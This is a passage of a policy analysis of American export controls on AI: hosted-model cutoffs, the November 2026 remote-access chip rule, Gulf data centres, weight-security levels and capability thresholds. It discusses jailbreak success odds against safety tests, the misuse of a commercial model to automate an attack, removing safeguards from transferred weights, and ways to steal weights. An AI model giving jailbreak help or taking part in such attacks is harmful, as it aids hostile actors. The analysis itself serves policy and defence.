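Fable 5's American users also lost access under the June order, so it was not selective in practice. The partial reopening of Mythos 5 suggests that selective denial is feasible when a service's users are a short list of known organisations, but not yet when anyone can join with an email address.

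The United States has well-established legal authority over the sale of advanced chips, though smugglers get around it. Its authority over access to hosted models is in doubt. Farrell and Newman describe a similar gap with the internet. The United States never turned its central position in the network into a chokepoint, partly because it had no institutions for ordering internet companies to cut other countries off, and partly because successive administrations thought open networks served American interests better.

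Under the PRISM programme, the American government watched people outside the United States by compelling technology companies to hand over records on them. Companies that host AI models are in a comparable position because users' requests pass through their servers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial AI model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic could describe the operation because the group had used Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no American company would have had a record of that use.

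When a provider cuts off a user, it loses both revenue and the ability to see what that user is doing. For some suspicious accounts, quiet monitoring may therefore be more useful than denying access. But surveillance also gives honest customers a reason to leave, and DeepL had built a business serving customers who worried about it.

### What customers did after June

Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while it benefits them on balance, and they argue that the more a privileged state exploits its position, the more others will work to weaken it. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China set out to make more of its own chips. Farrell and Newman consider defection by allies more dangerous, because Western European states already control some hubs and could set up others.

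CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* made a similar prediction about the January 2025 rule, which gave a large middle tier of countries only limited access to American chips. CSIS expected these countries to gradually leave American control without open revolt, and saw open-source models as a way for them to do so.

In June 2026 competitors reacted to the order within days. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order, but only the marketing can have been a response, because training a model takes longer than a day or two. Even Palantir,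 an American defence contractor, published a post advising customers to use open-weight models so that they would control their own fate.

The European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, including a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing infrastructure in Europe. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI argues that the cutoff fuelled this push, but the Commission's package must have been in preparation well before June. RUSI also doubts that the push will lead to real independence. By November, members of the European Parliament were calling for public bodies to buy more European cloud services, but European providers were still a fraction of the size of the American ones, according to Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace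 Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026).

Workloads move only when an organisation signs a contract with another provider and transfers its data and software, and there is far less evidence of this than of announcements like these.

The most quoted figure for actual use comes from OpenRouter, a routing platform. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The National Law Review also gives 61 per cent, but as the Chinese share of all the tokens OpenRouter processed in mid-2026 (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). On either measure, the June order cannot explain much of the rise, because the rise began in 2024 and Graylin and Rosenwasser published their figure less than three weeks after Lutnick's letter.

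OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service designed for switching between models. A large company that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI does not appear in the data. Counting tokens gives cheap models more weight than counting dollars would. The figure also does not show where users are, so an American start-up using Qwen adds to the Chinese share. However, the figure understates the Chinese share in one respect, because OpenRouter has no record of models that people run on their own machines, where open weights are most attractive. The 61 per cent is good evidence that price-sensitive developers will use Chinese models, but weak evidence about ministries, banks or hospitals.

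Cloud revenue shows no sign of customers leaving American operators. From July to September, the first full quarter after the order, worldwide cloud spending was 55 per cent higher than a year earlier. The three largest companies' combined share fell by two percentage points from the previous quarter, but Google gained, and ChannelNews reports that two other American companies, Anthropic and SpaceX/xAI, entered the world's top ten. One quarter is a short test, though, because large customers often sign cloud contracts for several years. The order also affected two models, not a cloud service. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* warns that the AI boom, which is concentrated in the United States, can hide shifts in the European business.

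American operators take the risk seriously. Microsoft has promised, in its published European commitments, to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services in Europe. This is some reassurance, but a court is unlikely to rule before a cutoff like the one in June takes effect.

### Sovereign clouds on American chips

People who doubt that the American advantage is eroding usually argue that the alternatives still depend on American technology. This can be true even of sovereign clouds, which a country or region keeps under its own law, usually with local owners or operators. The French provider OVHcloud is working with SambaNova, a Californian chip company, to speed up its AI services, and some of the "sovereign" clouds sold in Europe are local versions of the big American ones.

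Kaltheuner and Saari argue that European policy may even deepen the dependence. The European Union is paying for large data centres to train models, but a company that trains a model there may then serve it to customers from an American cloud. If Europe builds data centres for running models instead, American AI firms may be the only customers large enough to fill them.

Many sovereign models also start from another developer's weights. American models underlie more than a third of the sovereign projects that use an open base model, according to National Law Review. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the latest version of Singapore's SEA-LION use Qwen. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme because Naver's model relied on pre-trained components that were not independently developed.

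Most buyers do not need full independence, though the reply is right that it is rare. A hospital group that moves from a hosted American model to an open-weight one on its own Nvidia chips still depends on Nvidia, but it no longer risks losing the service overnight. If Washington refuses to sell it more chips, the existing ones will keep working for years, and the group has time to negotiate or look elsewhere. The publisher of a base model, whether in California or Hangzhou, has even less influence over a group that has already downloaded it. American chips inside a sovereign cloud let Washington influence how fast the cloud can grow, which is useful in a long negotiation but of little use in an emergency.

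### The case against denial and the case for it

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying others its best technology. They point out that the gap with China narrowed during three years of chip controls, and suggest that the controls pushed Chinese firms to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry, whose models they then gave away. They also argue that when a hosted model is suddenly cut off, every foreign government and business learns that relying on American AI is a risk, and the most convenient alternatives are Chinese.

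They also see harm at home. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals would prevent many of a company's own engineers from using its best model. Nor do export controls affect the industries where China leads, such as batteries, power generation and rare-earth refining. They propose keeping American models open to the world and regulating them at home. In a longer essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition with China is real but questions whether combining maximum acceleration with maximum denial is the only rational response.

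The point about chip controls is the weakest. The gap may have narrowed despite the controls, and Chinese laboratories with unlimited chips might have caught up sooner. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) observe that American chips helped power China's effort to catch up, and that key technology leaks to China while the controls weaken American firms' incentive to invest. If leakage is the problem, that supports better controls as much as fewer controls. The point about foreign engineers is a strong objection to the order of 12 June, but Lutnick's second letter showed that officials can exempt a company's staff. China's lead in batteries is irrelevant to whether a hostile intelligence service should have access to a model that can break into computers.

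The concern about the lesson customers draw is harder to answer because it depends on their trust in the US government, whatever happens in China. A buyer in Munich or Nairobi would have to believe that the government will treat it differently from an adversary, which the government did not do in June.

The strongest case for denial concedes that dependence will not last. The think tank FDD (2025) argues that chip controls need not be perfect to be useful, because they raise China's costs, slow its progress and give the United States time to expand allied supply. American Action Forum is more doubtful about the controls, but it finds that Western export controls during the Cold War also delayed the transfer of technology without preventing it. If a model has serious offensive abilities in cybersecurity, a delay of several months could be valuable because defenders with early access could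 fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves accept that such a model, if its safeguards failed, could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

On this view, the United States should use its leverage when the danger is great enough, even though some customers will leave afterwards. Keeping their business is a poor reason to give others access to a model with weapons capability.

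That argument is persuasive for hostile users but much less so for everyone else. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* supports denying advanced capabilities to strategic rivals but warns against throttling access for other customers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* likewise treats controlling too much as no less dangerous than controlling too little. Advocates of wide access do not necessarily want Chinese intelligence to have Mythos 5, and advocates of denial gain nothing from cutting off a German parts supplier. They disagree largely about whether the government can separate hostile users from other customers in practice. If it cannot, every denial reduces the trust that dependence on American cloud services requires.

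### A ministry chooses a model

Suppose a European health ministry wants a model to help process insurance claims. It can rent a hosted American model or run an open-weight model on chips it already owns. The following figures are invented. After all costs, the hosted model is worth €100 million a year to the ministry. The open-weight model is worth €80 million a year, because it is somewhat weaker and the ministry has to pay staff to run it. If the hosted model were cut off, the disruption and hurried move to a replacement would cost €150 million.

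The ministry should choose the hosted model if its €20 million advantage exceeds the expected loss from a cutoff, which is €150 million multiplied by the chance of a cutoff in a given year. The break-even chance is 20 divided by 150, or about 13 per cent. Before June 2026, officials might have put the chance at 1 per cent. After June, they might put it at 10 per cent, or 20 per cent if relations with Washington were bad.

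The ministry could also rent the American model and keep the open-weight one tested and ready as a fallback. Say this costs €6 million a year and reduces the damage from a cutoff to €30 million.

| Expected value per year (€ million) | 1% chance of cutoff | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model only | 98.5 | 85 | 70 |
| Local model only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Hosted model with local fallback | 93.7 | 91 | 88 |

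With these numbers, the fallback is the best choice when the chance of a cutoff is between 5 and about 47 per cent. The ministry would therefore respond to a credible threat by arranging the fallback, and would leave only if it thought a cutoff much more likely.

The American provider would keep the contract and the revenue, and Synergy's market-share figures would stay the same. But a cutoff would now cost the ministry €30 million instead of €150 million, so Washington would have lost four-fifths of its leverage over this customer. Steady cloud revenue in the autumn of 2026 therefore does not show whether the June order did any harm. The number of customers that now maintain a fallback would be better evidence, but neither they nor their suppliers have much reason to publish it.

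If the fallback uses a Chinese open-weight model, the ministry has to check the model for security flaws and has no guarantee that the developer will publish the next version. The fallback's chips will eventually need replacing, probably with American ones. Hedging would stop being worthwhile if the ministry came to believe that the chance of a cutoff was below 5 per cent. Washington could bring that about by stating in advance which users it would cut off and on what evidence, and then keeping to that rule.

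## Two kinds of foreign training and how each can be restricted

BIS has published such a rule in one area. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has specified which customers of data centres outside the United States need a licence to use American chips, and above what amount of computing power. It targets Chinese companies that train models on rented chips and does almost nothing about the separate problem of American companies training their own models abroad.

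Suppose a Chinese AI company rents 5,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a model. When the training ends, the company has the weights and can copy them to Shanghai or publish them. The US government fears that a rival will gain the capability, and that risk is nearly the same whether the chips are in Malaysia, Germany or Texas.

Suppose instead that an American developer trains its next model in Abu Dhabi. Only the developer is supposed to have the weights, but the location could let others get access. An intelligence service could bribe a technician, or the host government could seize the servers during a crisis or threaten to cut the power unless the developer gave it access to the model. A rule about customers would not help because the customer is American. A security standard for the building would help, but not in the Malaysian case, where the company that owns the weights is the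 one that will misuse them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres.

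The central provision, a new section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

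The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system. According to National Law Review, a digital link between the sites is enough. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading 2,000 chips over four buildings and running them as one cluster. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. It would struggle to run one large training job across them, but it could run five smaller ones.

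The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" the listed companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, citing the rule's preamble, that this includes computing power provided to a customer from elsewhere that trains a model for a D:5 company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation. The last category could be broad. For example, if a German developer rents 1,000 H100s in Ireland and supplies its model to a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese parent, the data centre may need a licence, even though no Chinese company rented any chips.

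A chip seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but BIS has made it hard to claim ignorance. The seller must find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also warn the buyer that switching to the restricted use later will need a licence.

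Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS allows no licence exceptions, but it will review applications case by case. Case-by-case review is more lenient than its general policy on shipping advanced chips to China itself. Since 2022 that policy has been a presumption of denial, except for the class of chips that BIS opened to case-by-case review in January 2026.

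The one exclusion covers computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for each user. This needs no licence as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. A Chinese shopping site or video platform can therefore keep running its recommendations on rented American chips, but the rule applies if it uses them to train a language model.

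The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed in Texas have never been exported, so a Chinese company can rent them without triggering section 744.24. This is odd if the aim is to keep the capability from a rival. The best argument for it is that American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas and order it to stop. On 26 June 2026 two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would be much weaker than a licence requirement because reporting would be voluntary.

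### The older 50 per cent test

BIS also used the new rule to reinterpret an October 2023 rule, which requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. BIS now says this requirement has always covered chips in third countries if such an entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS tells companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

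That seems to conflict with BIS's own cloud opinions, which allowed such rentals, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

The two tests cover different data centres. National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP. At that figure, a small operator that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company provides 9.5 million TPP. That is below the new threshold, but it is 60 per cent of the operator's capacity, so the older rule applies as BIS reads it. A large operator that rents out 1,000 of its 20,000 H100s provides 15.8 million TPP and needs a licence under the new rule, although the Chinese company uses only 5 per cent of the site. An operator with 1,500 H100s could rent 700 of them to the same company without triggering either test.

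Nvidia has adopted the 50 per cent figure in its own sales policy. It told buyers in November that it would stop selling chips to anyone who rents out more than half of their processors to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit. In December it said it would also require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track where its processors are. Such software can show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in Shenzhen, but it can't show who is renting the chip.

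### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold of about 750 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second. The share of its peak that a cluster reaches in training is called utilisation, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for a well-run one. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total comes to:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

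The table compares this with a run of 10^26 operations and with the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence.

| | H100s | Operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | about 750 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance | about 1,700 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Training run of 10^26 | about 32,500 | 10^26 |

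A company at the threshold would therefore need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Training at eight-bit precision could roughly halve that time, but the run would still take about five years or more. The rule has a wide safety margin for preventing a company from training a model of that size from scratch on rented chips.

The margin is narrower for models that use computing power efficiently. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 750 H100s supplies 18,000 chip-hours a day, so it could do the same work in about five months. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open-weight models at its release in December 2024, though it is well behind the frontier now. The chip-hour figure excludes the research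 and failed experiments before the final run.

Further training of an existing model takes much less computation. A common rule of thumb is that training uses six operations per active weight for each token. Training an open-weight model with 40 billion active weights on another trillion tokens, a large amount for this purpose, would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which a cluster at the threshold could finish in nine or ten days. A Chinese company that wanted to make a published model better at finding software flaws could therefore rent enough chips abroad without anyone needing a licence.

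### A trigger based on customers and volume

The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered and how much computing power it gets, and none of the section's conditions concerns what a model can do. A data centre needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese weather service for forecasting typhoons. But section 744.24 would not apply if a private company in a country outside D:5 rented 30,000 H100s to build a model for breaking into computers, unless the company was working for, or supplying, someone in a listed country. The recommender exclusion does depend on what the computing power is for, but it singles out one harmless use and does not distinguish among the rest.

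A rule on chips is practical because it applies before there is a model to test. BIS can count chips and look up a customer's parent company, and a data centre can do the same before it signs a contract. Customers may also not know, or not admit, what their model will be able to do. Case-by-case review lets officials ask about the purpose of the training and grant a licence to the weather service, but the applicant still has to wait for an answer.

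In May 2025 BIS had tried a test tied more closely to weapons. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement that made it a red flag to supply chips to a data centre training models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, because the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model which could support such uses also risked being put on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American items. But suppliers had to judge what a customer's future model might support, and few chip distributors can do that. The November rule used a test of quantity instead, which is easier to apply but has lost most of the connection to weapons.

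### The legal basis and the Remote Access Security Act

The November rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order against Anthropic because it concerns physical chips, which are clearly subject to the regulations. BIS treats a data centre's switch to restricted customers as a transfer of the chips within the foreign country, and does not claim that renting out a chip exports it.

This reasoning works best for a data centre that takes on a Chinese customer after the rule took effect. It is weaker for one that was already serving that customer, because the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the 90-day provision does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat of future restrictions may be enough anyway, since a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

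WilmerHale also questions whether the 2018 Act lets BIS regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. Baker McKenzie explains that the bill would extend existing export controls to remote access to American goods, software or technology if officials determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Officials could in principle consider what a model can do when making that determination. The bill also covers software, so it might give the Commerce Department a basis for requiring licenses for access to hosted models as well as rented chips.

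The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. The bill lapses if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

A different bill may become law first. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. That Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and it includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely accessing advanced chips in overseas data centres. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If the provisions become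 law, a court would have less reason to ask whether BIS went beyond the 2018 Act, at least for chips.

### American developers in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, American companies are helping to build some of the largest data centres planned outside the United States. President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* (2025) says OpenAI and Oracle will operate a one-gigawatt section, and that the first 200 megawatts should open in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the main company is Humain, owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025, Humain announced a data centre of more than 500 megawatts with the American developer xAI.

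In Abu Dhabi, an American operator runs the computers in a building that a company close to the host government built. The operator decides who can log in and what software runs, while the owner and the state control the land, the electricity and the police. This should make it hard for G42 to give a Chinese company access unnoticed, but it offers much less protection against the Emirati government itself.

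Chips for either country need a licence. BIS extended this requirement to both in October 2023, with a presumption of approval unless the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule requires a licence for the Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Other law firms' summaries mention new requirements only for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If Holland & Knight is right, approved companies in the Emirates no longer need a licence for each shipment.

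In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department's announcement did not describe those requirements. It also did not say whether anyone could use the chips to train a frontier model or only to serve existing ones.

The quantity is enough for training. At about 2.25 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, 35,000 chips connected in one cluster could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, a hundred times what a company could do at the November threshold.

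The companies' public statements suggest that they plan mainly to serve models. OpenAI promoted the Abu Dhabi site as a source of computing power for people within 2,000 miles. Microsoft, which has its own data centres in the country, said in November 2025 that it was using its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. But a company that mostly serves models from a site may still be free to train them there. Whether it is probably depends on licence conditions that the public announcements leave out.

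The Gulf companies also train their own models. If G42 trains one on its 35,000 chips, the weights belong to an Emirati company. Section 744.24 does not apply unless G42 is working for, or supplying, a company in a listed country. A licence for a Gulf campus therefore has to address two risks, possibly in the same building: a foreign developer may acquire a dangerous capability, and someone may steal an American developer's weights.

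### The Diffusion Rule's limits on location

The 2025 Diffusion Rule directly limited where companies could put their chips. As a "universal validated end user", an American or allied cloud company could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia was among the 18 closest allies.

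The rule would have required an American cloud company with a million H100s to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and allowed it to place at most 70,000 in the Emirates. The company's largest cluster would therefore have stayed in the United States or an allied country. The rule would not have prevented frontier training in the Gulf, because 70,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. The limit was a share of the company's total, so it would have grown as the company bought more chips.

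These limits ended with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries instead exempts recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. A separate alert in National Law Review (2026) lists the report's required contents, including the parties, destination, product, TPP and quantity. The list does not mention what the chips will be used for or how well the building is guarded.

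American ownership is a sensible test for the risk that someone will resell the chips or rent them to a Chinese customer. It doesn't address the risk of theft or seizure, which depends on where the data centre is and who can get into it. An American company could fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips and train its best model there, and under the exemption BIS would learn only how many chips had arrived.

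### Security levels for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) is the usual reference for how well a developer protects its weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking in, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker that the protections should stop |
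|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber units |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The measures become more demanding at each level. A developer starts with ordinary good practice, then reduces the number of copies and of people with access, and narrows the connections through which anyone could send out a file of that size. At the top level, SL5, it needs isolated networks and close help from national security agencies. Nevo and colleagues thought developers at the time could not reach SL5 without such help.

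These levels do not depend on the country, but moving a data centre can change which attackers it faces. A site in Texas has to withstand foreign intelligence services that work remotely or through a few recruits. A site in Abu Dhabi faces the same services, and its host government can also issue staff visas, inspect deliveries and send in soldiers. Protections that amount to SL4 in Texas might fall short of SL4 against the host government in Abu Dhabi.

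Encryption helps most against seizure. If the weights are encrypted on disk and the keys are in the United States, the developer can withhold the keys so that soldiers who seize the disks can't use them. But the chips have to work on decrypted weights while the model is running, which leaves the weights exposed. Confidential computing reduces that exposure by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. It is less reliable against someone with prolonged physical access to the machine, which a host government is more likely to have than a hacker. No encryption prevents coercion, because a government can demand access by threatening to cut the power.

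### Training abroad compared with serving abroad

A ban on training abroad does not by itself keep a model's weights in the country, because a foreign data centre also needs the complete weights to serve the model. A thief in Abu Dhabi could steal the same file whether the developer trained the model there or copied it there from Texas.

Training does expose more, however. The developer has to bring its training code and data to the site, and probably some of its engineers, and a thief could learn from these together how to make the next model. The site also holds early versions of the model that have not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Most importantly, the weights are abroad before anyone has tested what the model can do. A developer that trains at home can test the finished model first, then decide which data centres are secure enough to receive it. Testing first matters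 most when a model turns out to be more capable than expected.

No general rule requires an American developer to train in the United States. For a site in the Gulf, BIS could attach conditions to the chip licence, such as an American operator, keys held in the United States, a minimum security level or a ban on frontier training. Exporting chips to Ireland normally requires no licence, so BIS would have to send the developer an is-informed letter or write a new rule to impose the same conditions there. BIS therefore has the most control over training in the countries where theft and coercion are the greater worry. It would lose some of that control if the exception that Holland & Knight describes for preapproved entities removes some of the licences.

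A licence that allows serving but forbids training would also be hard to enforce. Traditional training is fairly easy to recognise, because thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and exchange data constantly, whereas the load from customers rises and falls during the day. But developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts the weights based on the results. Most of the computing power goes into generating the attempts, which looks much like serving customers. A developer could generate them in Abu Dhabi and update the weights in Texas, and the licence's drafters would have to decide whether that counts as training abroad.

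## What counts as a serious weapons capability

Officials who want to test a finished model before it leaves the country have to know what they are testing for. In the dispute over Fable 5, neither Anthropic nor its critics had said how much help a model must give, to whom, and compared with what other tools, before it counts as a weapon.

### Uplift to a particular actor on a particular task

A model has a weapons capability if it makes a particular actor much more likely to complete a particular harmful task than other available tools would. If the actor's chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the model's uplift is p₁ − p₀. Researchers often report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead, which can give a very different impression. For example, if the chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the ratio is 3, but the uplift is only 0.002 and the actor will still almost certainly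 fail.

The actor matters because a model can only supply what the actor lacks. Guidance that saves a student months does little for a scientist who has spent a career in a state weapons programme. The task matters because making a weapon takes many steps, and help with an early one, such as reading the literature, may not raise the chance of finishing at all. A capability is serious only if completing the task would also cause great harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

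People often leave out the baseline when they describe how much a model helps its users. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. This suits a company that wants to know how much danger AI as a whole has added, and it stops the bar from rising each time a competitor releases something dangerous. A government deciding on an export restriction also needs to know what the foreign user could get elsewhere if the United States refused. If Anthropic's tests of the two models were right, exploit code from Fable 5 could be a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and no uplift over the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

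### Scientific skill, public knowledge and safeguards

A model that answers virology questions better than most virologists is useful to vaccine researchers, and a high score alone does not make it a weapon. Written tests involve neither a novice nor a laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

A model can provide uplift even when every fact in its answers is public, because it can pick the relevant facts out of thousands of papers and explain why a user's own experiment failed. Textbook facts add little by themselves, since the actor could read the textbook. A better way to measure uplift than checking whether the facts are public is to give one group the model and the internet, give a similar group the internet alone, and compare the results.

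Safeguards change what users can get from a model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not what the underlying model can do. Officials assessing hosted access should therefore consider what a determined user can get from the model despite the safeguards. Before a transfer of weights, they should test the model without safeguards, because the recipient can remove them.

A model that refuses most harmful requests can still give an attacker a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors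 accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which the attacker adjusts its approach after each answer and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have made voluntary written commitments to add protections if their models reach certain capabilities. The table summarizes each threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's framework. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 is its label for novel ones.

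| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon from start to finish, which would otherwise take one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
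| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody if the model controls the equipment | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None stated |
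| OpenAI High, cyber | Any attacker | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Anyone who can state a goal | Finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and writing working exploits unaided, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish | None stated |

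In its footnotes to CB-2, Anthropic specifies that the weapon must be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

No threshold in the table specifies the required uplift as a number. A developer could run a large experiment, find that its model makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and still not know whether this is "significant" or "meaningful". Anthropic admits it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

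Anthropic's policy also has thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks, so Anthropic had set no formal limit on the capability behind the June order. OpenAI does have cyber limits, though it may change them. It was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September.

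### Biological weapons

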